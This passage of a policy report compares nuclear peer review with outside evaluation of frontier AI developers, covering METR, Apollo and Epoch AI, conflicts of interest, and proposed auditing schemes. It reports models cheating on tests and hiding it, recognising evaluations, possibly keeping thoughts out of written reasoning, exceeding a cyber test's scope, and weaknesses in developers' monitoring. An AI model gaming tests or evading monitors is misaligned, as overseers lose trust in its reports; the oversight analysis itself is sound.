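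The Canadian figures come from *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a staff presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC. The French results come from *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French regulator, ASNR. The British figures come from a news item by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026), which mentions only praise. The United Kingdom may still have received criticism, since a regulator may prefer to announce its successes. The totals come from the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026).

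Praise and criticism were almost equal overall, with 229 items of praise and 221 Challenges or Suggestions. But in the five countries with figures for both, there were 28 items of praise and only 11 Challenges, Suggestions or "key issues". These countries have experienced regulators and may well deserve the praise. Some of the praise was for taking part in peer review. The groups commended France for its commitment to OSART missions, and Switzerland and the United Kingdom for joining a European peer review of fire protection.

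None of the Challenges given to Sweden, Switzerland and Belgium concerned a badly run plant or a regulator that was too close to the industry. Sweden's two Challenges were to balance the regulator's staff between old and new reactors and to get the government to adopt a national strategy for nuclear skills. Switzerland's only Challenge also concerned a national skills strategy. Belgium's two were to secure funding for its regulator and to manage a programme of work on two ageing reactors.

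Regulators are prominent in the delegations, and they have little reason to resist an international finding that they need more money and staff, since they can show it to their finance ministries. Governments in the United Nations' human rights reviews chose safe topics for their allies, and nuclear regulators may be doing something similar for one another. But the shortage of skilled staff is also a real problem, which the Convention on Nuclear Safety meeting listed among the issues that many countries share, so a candid reviewer might have chosen the same subject.

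Countries also help write the criticism they receive. Before the meeting, the organisers encouraged members to propose Challenges, Suggestions and Good Practices. CNSC staff noted that the peer review was "not always robust", citing the fact that countries sometimes draft their own Challenges. Their account is believable because Canada did well at the meeting and they had no obvious reason to belittle it. The Swiss Challenge closely follows the conclusion of a study that Switzerland had already described to the group. Canada's new Challenge was to carry out existing recommendations from an independent assessment of its regulator's safety culture. A country that names its own weakness may be more honest than its reviewers, but the group is then approving a self-assessment.

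IAEA teams found much more to criticise in the same countries:

| Country | IAEA review of the regulator | Treaty review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7 recommendations and 13 suggestions in 2021 | 1 Challenge, no Suggestions |
| Belgium | 17 recommendations and 15 suggestions in 2023 | 2 Challenges, no Suggestions |

Most of this difference has little to do with politeness. The IAEA's team spent almost two weeks in Belgium, whereas a country group has five days for about 14 countries. The group could also see the IAEA's results and may have seen no point in repeating them. Still, the comparison shows that a country can have a long list of known weaknesses and receive no Suggestions in a treaty review. When IAEA reviewers returned to Belgium in March 2026, 14 of their 15 suggestions were closed, but only 8 of their 17 recommendations. The country group mentioned this a month later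 but didn't make the nine open recommendations a Challenge, although another group had issued much the same kind of Challenge over Canada's unfinished recommendations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety summary acknowledges that groups used different methods and reached different results.

Inattention is a further explanation for thin reviews. Of the 98 members, 33 asked no written questions in 2026, including eight of the 14 members of Switzerland's group, two of which also did not come to Vienna. Countries outside a group can also send questions, and CNSC staff counted 254 from Canada to 22 countries, so a few active members ask many of the questions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety report on Belgium refers to the continued operation of "Tihange 4 and Doel 3", but Belgium has no Tihange 4, and Doel 3 has closed. The drafters meant Tihange 3 and Doel 4, which they name correctly elsewhere.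 The mistake appears twice in the final text, which the whole group had agreed. This suggests that nobody read it very closely, and reviewers who miss such a mistake are likely to miss other things, however independent they are.

The clearest case of softened wording at the 2026 Convention on Nuclear Safety meeting concerned Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. The main text of the meeting's summary mentions only a member's "loss of control" of an installation "as a result of armed conflict", without naming Russia or Ukraine in that passage. Members had to agree the summary by consensus, and according to ASNR, much of the debate over the draft was about Ukraine. Canada and other countries then signed a separate, stronger statement that called for an immediate end to Russia's invasion and occupation. Russia, as a member, could withhold its consent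 to the summary, so the need for agreement can weaken a text even when the reviewers are openly hostile to the country concerned.

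## Who reviews frontier AI developers today, and what their published reviews show

Few of the outside reviewers of frontier AI developers work for another developer. Most are third-party evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety claims but build no frontier models. Developers have no arrangement like the one for nuclear safety, in which governments review one another and know that their own turn comes the same week. An offended developer can't review an evaluator in return, but it can refuse the evaluator the models, documents and interviews it needs for its next review. In the earlier model, L therefore becomes the loss of access. Because there are so few frontier developers, an evaluator will almost certainly need access to the same one again.

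### The evaluators and their careers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes some of the most detailed reviews. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, apart from its leaders and policy staff. A large WANO team has about as many people as METR's whole technical staff.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Epoch AI builds benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

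No public count covers all evaluators or shows how many have worked for a developer or later joined one. Individual careers show only that some people move between evaluators and the AI industry. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Tom Cunningham, an economist on its technical staff, both used to work at OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI agents. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so it probably recruits from the same group of people as the developers. Good pay gives evaluators less reason to please a developer in the hope of a job, though a nonprofit has no shares to offer them.

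Evaluators also know one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system of outside audits for AI developers. Its 48 authors include three people from METR, two from Apollo and one from Epoch AI, but nobody who gave a frontier developer as an affiliation. According to the paper, its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Still, if Apollo confirmed one of METR's findings, this would be weaker evidence than confirmation from someone without such ties.

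### Fees, donors, free access and shares

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but Apollo could still lose the next contract after a critical evaluation. US audit firms usually changed their peer reviewer after a bad grade, and an AI developer that pays its evaluator could do the same. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

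METR relies on donations, and in the six months to August 2026 it received commitments of about $71 million. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Epoch AI publishes a list of its donors and the amounts they gave. The largest donor listed is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

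Donors to evaluators can have ties to AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led an early investment round in Anthropic. He is also a prominent funder of research on the dangers of AI, so it isn't obvious whether he would want an evaluator to be lenient or strict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both METR and Epoch AI. Evaluators that share donors may come to share ideas about which risks matter, even if no donor comments on a review.

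METR accepts a good deal of free model use from developers. Paying for it would not make METR much more independent, because unreleased models are not on sale. The developers decided what METR could test in its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026), and OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions (METR, 2026).

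Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain. These policies are sensible, but Apollo has published only some details of its own, and outsiders can't tell how often it has excluded someone.

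### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented dispute over an evaluator's ties concerned Epoch AI's initially undisclosed partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. These problems formed the core of FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model that December, Besiroglu wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post.

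In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu apologised. He acknowledged that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and their solutions, and said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

Epoch AI had also kept a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems the company had than on equally difficult ones from this set, people would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had trained on the problems it had. The dispute did not show that OpenAI had broken its promise or that Epoch AI had softened a result. But people who read about o3's score in December had no easy way to find out that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. The mathematicians also could not take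 OpenAI's involvement into account when they decided whether to contribute.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. The companies looked for problems such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. These tests are the closest frontier developers have come to the reciprocal reviews that US accountants banned.

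Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to be about as well aligned as its own models, or better. It was more critical of the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it found too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when these conflicted with a user's. But Claude resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, less well than o3 did, and it refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

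These criticisms are substantive, and rivalry doesn't easily explain Anthropic's praise for o3. The two companies were on poor terms, since a few weeks earlier Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. But both presented the exchange as a model for the industry, and a bitter public quarrel over the results would have undermined that. OpenAI called it "first-of-its-kind", and Anthropic hoped it would help to "establish production-ready best practices".

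The companies tested only each other's public models, as VentureBeat reported. They did not review unreleased models, security or how each company used its own AI internally. The testing also took place before OpenAI released GPT-5. By the time the results came out later that month, GPT-5 was the default in ChatGPT, so Anthropic's sharpest criticism concerned models that OpenAI was already replacing. The criticism therefore probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, though nobody need have planned it that way.

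The two companies published at the same time, as with Airbnb's hidden reviews, so neither could answer the other's published criticism in its own review. But they could have discussed their drafts, and each had to expect the other to test its models again. To find out whether they held back, a third party would have had to run the same tests on the same models and compare the results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

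Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little danger of catastrophe. By early November 2026, METR had published five reviews of these reports, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. These reviews are the closest thing in AI to a series of published peer review reports, but they all concern the same developer. Together with one exchange between rivals, they are very little evidence from which to judge an industry.

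The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explained that Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the criticisms. A review ought to lead to such revisions, but the published version gives a better impression of Anthropic's first draft than that draft deserved.

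METR also got Anthropic to correct a mistake. It asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that it might have been more than that. METR had planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview by publication. It was also unable to publish the answers. In its response, Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, but didn't endorse every concern.

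METR's next review was harsher than its 2025 one, whereas a reviewer afraid of losing access might have been expected to soften its criticism. In 2025, METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 3 of the 16 claims it rated. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March 2026 and covering Claude Opus 4.6, found such problems with 8 of 15 and changed the label for them from "Non-critical" to "Significant issue(s)". Anthropic may simply have made a weaker case, since a more capable model is harder to prove safe.

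METR had two main objections. The first was that models can recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in Anthropic's tests was weaker evidence than the company believed. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers when someone followed up.

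METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on these employees. Yet it wrote only that Anthropic's phrasing "somewhat overstates the results" and classed the problem as minor. By METR's definition, a minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, so the label may be correct. A less friendly reviewer might have put more emphasis on the almost one-third of participants who changed their minds in the direction that suited Anthropic's argument. METR published the numbers, so readers can judge whether it was too lenient.

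Despite its criticism, METR disagreed with none of the 15 claims. It agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one. US accounting firms' peer reviews often took the same form, listing weaknesses under a favourable overall opinion. The risk may well have been very low, but METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers don't have that evidence before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful.

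In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. This time it wrote that the report did not "adequately support its conclusion". It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

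For both reviews, METR published the original alongside a version it wrote after Anthropic had revised its report or promised changes. In the March case, it also listed the two significant and six minor issues it had dropped. These disclosures make softening between drafts much easier to detect, and are roughly what outsiders would get if WANO published its reviewers' observation notes.

The weak point is that METR withdrew or downgraded several criticisms after Anthropic gave it further information in "private correspondence" that the public has not seen. One criticism concerned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had. METR may have learned something that answered its objection, or it may have been too easily persuaded. Private information did not always help Anthropic. When the company told METR that one of its own experiments had methodological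 problems, METR wrote that this made it slightly more worried about undetected problems in the others.

### Who controls the final text

Developers usually have some say over what an evaluator publishes. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's staff, has listed what METR removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including details of OpenAI's answers and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The next month, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

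| Subject of METR's review | What the developer could do | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Review the text first | METR removed some details, with no effect on its conclusions or tone |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Review the text first | Anthropic made no changes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
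| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Edit METR's draft summary | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes, none to the conclusions |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, which Brundage and colleagues say developers and evaluators rarely make public. But the last column is METR's account of its own independence. A veto can also affect a review without being used. If an evaluator softens the first draft because the developer will read it, the developer will have nothing to remove. Similarly, eBay's sellers seldom had to retaliate to keep buyers quiet.

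METR's terms have improved, but the public now sees less of the evidence. In March 2026, METR wanted developers to give up their general right of veto and keep only the right to redact. Its November assessment came close to this. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. In March, redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions. In November, METR had much deeper access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them.

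Even so, METR used that access to challenge Anthropic's public wording. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

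Here the developer softened the wording, and the evaluator exposed it. A reviewer mainly trying to please Anthropic would probably have left "not yet by a factor of 2" unchallenged, since it was true of the central estimate.

### What happened to access after bad reviews

METR kept its access to Anthropic after its harshest criticism. In September 2026, four months after the May review, it evaluated two new Claude models before their release, and in October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI also gave METR access again after METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated heavily on its tests. By October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several.

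This counts against the idea that developers routinely punish candour, though two developers and one evaluator are a tiny sample. Anthropic was also under pressure to open up. It had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment in September, and had signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR is also well known, so dropping it after a critical review would look bad. A developer could more easily drop a small, little-known evaluator, perhaps without anyone noticing.

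METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and this includes information about its relationships with developers (METR, 2026). It has good reasons to keep information confidential, since a leak about an unreleased model could end its access. But if a developer had quietly refused METR something after a critical review, that refusal might also be confidential.

### Second looks

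GPT-5.6 Sol offers the best chance to compare reviewers, because three organisations examined it within a few months. METR found the highest rate of cheating among the public models it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, and approved it with these findings included.

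Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* objects that METR spent a good part of its review's short summary explaining why OpenAI's own reports of misbehaviour were "a reassuring sign". METR reasoned that OpenAI had detected these problems, which were fairly obvious, and had reported them.

This is less reassuring given Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor. The model may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed without writing it down. If it was keeping such thoughts out of its written reasoning, OpenAI can learn less from obvious misbehaviour about what else might be going on.

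In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. Two of the 19 events it identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. This finding fits what METR reported in June, so it doesn't show that METR missed or hid a weakness. All three organisations had a working relationship with OpenAI, so none of these results allows a comparison with an unconnected reviewer.

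METR itself also took a second look. In March 2026 it published its review of the Opus 4.6 report, which relied partly on Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR had recommended testing such monitoring. Two weeks later, it announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had not hidden these in its earlier review. They suggest that even candid evaluators will miss things a hands-on test can find if they mainly read a developer's documents.

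Anthropic also disclosed a lapse that outside reviewers had not reported. For eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make known chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, describes the gap and the higher risk rating that followed. METR's reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research, so the gap was outside their scope, much as Fukushima's sea wall was outside WANO's. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the whole August report but had not, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

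None of these cases shows an evaluator concealing a serious weakness. But evaluators examine few developers and have published detailed reviews for only about a year. At Peach Bottom, outsiders learned what INPO had left out of its formal report only because a scandal led to the release of letters and field notes. No comparable internal notes from an AI evaluator have become public.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

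All nuclear operators must host WANO's reviews, while AI developers mostly choose whether to let evaluators in. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of outside reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which is among those five companies. The companies that most need a detailed review may therefore be the least likely to have one. Voluntary access also gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism, if they fear that a harsh report would deter a hesitant developer.

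AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators do. Rivalry could make a developer exaggerate another's faults, but there is little sign of this in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, it has more clearly encouraged secrecy. Anthropic explained its redactions in November as a way to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. An AI developer therefore has a legitimate reason to hide evidence that outsiders need to check a review. Nuclear operators can show visiting colleagues almost everything, because a plant has fewer secrets that would help another plant overtake it.

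Staff movement between reviewers and developers could bias reviews in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic may go easy on it, while someone who left OpenAI unhappily may be too hard on it. METR names the contributors to some of its reviews, so researchers could test this by comparing reviews by people who later joined a developer with reviews by people who did not, though collecting enough cases will take years.

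The most encouraging difference is that AI developers and their evaluators are often criticised in public. A WANO reviewer who writes a weak report has little to fear from journalists, who will never read it. In AI, a publication that covers the field criticised METR for reassuring readers about GPT-5.6 Sol. A contractor exposed Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI in a forum post. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised even Anthropic, for "questionable military engagements". Evaluators can therefore damage their reputations by being lenient, if critics can see enough of the evidence to notice.

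However, critics have few agreed standards for judging a review. INPO and WANO compare a plant with written standards of excellence, but in AI the developer often writes the standard itself and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's updated threshold for automated AI research, and METR then questioned the company's judgement on that subject. The report also includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments, and Claude is likely to share some of Anthropic's blind spots.

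Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers and place the best current practice at the lowest, where an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they don't think such an audit is feasible yet. An evaluator today can therefore write a candid report that is wrong because the developer left something out.

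## Proposed review bodies for AI and whether their design prevents softening

Since July 2026, developers, members of Congress and the White House have each proposed ways to make outside review of frontier AI routine. The plans differ most in how much power developers would keep over their reviewers.

### A self-regulator with nobody above it

According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on July 14. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by US brokerage firms and writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Unlike WANO's visiting reviewers, FINRA's examiners are permanent staff, so a firm they criticise will never review them in return. But the firms fund their salaries, and some examiners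 may hope to work for a brokerage later.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help design the tests. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, quotes him as writing that the evaluations "would be developed in consultation with Frontier Labs". The body would create hidden tests of its own only "eventually". Consultation makes sense at first, since developers know their models best, but it could leave gaps in the tests, as happened when nuclear operators decided what WANO would review.

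The same post cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them punished for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of securities, and called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. He may be right, but a low count of sanctions could reflect either weak enforcement or little misconduct, just as a mild peer review report could reflect either a lenient reviewer or little to criticize.

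OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

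The plan drops government oversight, which is an important part of the FINRA model. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can act against FINRA if it fails to enforce them. Nobody would have those powers over the Standards Authority, so it would lack the extra incentive for vigilance that public regulation provided in Nuñez's model.

The journalist 李 relays more details from The Information's sources in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into concrete standards, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this, but some members of the group think it has too few resources.

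The Authority's power to certify auditors matters most for whether they soften their criticism. An auditor who offends a client normally risks losing only that client, but he could lose all his clients if they jointly control certification. The Authority could reduce this risk by leaving certification to staff whom the developers cannot dismiss, or by letting auditors appeal to someone outside the industry. The published accounts mention neither safeguard, and Stan notes that the companies have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

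The list of possible leaders shows how small the field is. The companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House AI adviser until June and previously a partner at a venture capital firm, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the working group. But if Barnes took such a post, METR might need a certificate from a body that its founder advised.

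Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that the Authority could hinder new competitors, especially makers of open models. A standard can be too strict for newcomers and too lenient for the companies that wrote it, for example if it requires expensive paperwork that large developers already produce.

### An auditor by December 31

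On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A developer should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and a committee of independent directors who receive everyone's reports and make sure managers fix the problems. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

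*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on December 3. By December 31, each will form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened the board committee. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

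Having the auditor report to directors is better than having it report only to the managers whose work it criticises. At Peach Bottom, INPO went to a committee of the board only after the plant had shut down. But the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job only as "to monitor model safety". It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result.

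The deadlines also let a developer hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will check. The developer chooses its auditor and writes much of what it will be audited against, so the auditor could truthfully report that the company met its own standards even if they were too low.

The shortage of qualified auditors might protect them from losing business after a harsh report. Six companies are each looking for an auditor within four weeks, so an auditor who loses one client should have little trouble finding another. But this protection depends on developers having to choose a qualified auditor. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes its auditor can hire a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model.

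### Licensed verifiers and government examiners

In their January proposal, Brundage and colleagues had recommended stronger protections than the accord contains. They wanted auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and contracts to include standard terms meant to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before taking on certain roles. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of only checking against the company's, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Private organisations would do the auditing, while governments would set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent work.

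The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

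Simultaneous delivery would prevent a developer from negotiating over the finished report before the government sees it, though the developer and verifier might already have discussed a draft. The person leading the assessment would also have to certify that the report omits no material information. This requirement is aimed at softening by omission, but a verifier could still describe a weakness too mildly.

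The bill's licensing rules would give verifiers a reason to be candid. If a model that a verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence. The verifier could keep it by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. A verifier unsure whether to report a borderline weakness would therefore be safer reporting it. But verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, leaving readers unable to pick out the serious ones.

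Another clause discourages candour. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that had caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few organisations might be willing to do the work. But it doesn't cover a developer's lawsuit over an unfavourable report, so it protects a verifier who was too lenient better than one who was too harsh.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill in July. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. Some states are trying similar schemes. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut can approve up to five verifiers in a pilot programme, and their certificates would help developers in court. A similar Californian bill failed.

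Government staff could do the examinations instead. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have already found problems that developers fixed before release. But they doubt that governments could hire enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough, to do most of the auditing. Government examiners have no client to lose, though they still need the developer's cooperation if access is voluntary.

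| Design | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who reads the report | What follows a bad finding | Whether the developer can later review or hire the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of independent directors | The directors should make sure managers fix it; no legal penalty | No limits announced |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Undecided, but the Authority would certify auditors | Not announced | Not announced | Enforcement powers not set out | No limits announced; developers might influence the auditor's certification |
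| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, under terms that discourage shopping for leniency | Undecided; they want alternatives to payment by the developer | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; others see a summary or redacted copy | Mainly pressure from customers, investors and insurers | Hiring only after a waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | Government and developer together; the public sees a redacted copy | The developer must respond within 14 days; the government can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | Left to later regulations on conflicts of interest |
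| Government examiners | The government | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The government and developer; publication depends on the law | Depends on the law; developers now fix problems voluntarily | No return review; hiring possible unless the law forbids it |

Every design that lets developers choose the reviewer would leave the reviewer at least partly dependent on them. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to making leniency risky for reviewers, but only if someone notices the leniency.

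### What each remedy would cost in a small field

Each cause of softening has a fairly obvious remedy, but nearly all the remedies use up qualified people, who are already scarce.

If reviewers fear losing a client, someone other than the client should choose and pay them. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund that would do both. Developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be about $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. Two contributions at the top of that range would exceed the roughly $71 million in donations that METR secured in six months. The Gujarat reform that made pollution auditors more honest included both central payment and random assignment.

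Random assignment is less effective when there are few organisations to choose from. If only three can assess a developer and reviews take place every six months, each will return every 18 months on average, often enough for both sides to care about the relationship. The draw might also send specialists in AI scheming to examine safeguards against biological weapons. Drawing separately for each subject would avoid this, but some subjects might then have only one or two candidates.

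A fund would also not stop developers from controlling METR's access. The remedy for that is a right of access that a developer can't withdraw after a bad review. The FRONTIER Act would give this right to the verifier a developer chooses, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. A developer with the minimum covered revenue takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would be more than a fifth of its revenue. A much larger company might prefer to pay the fine, and any developer could still choose a different verifier next time.

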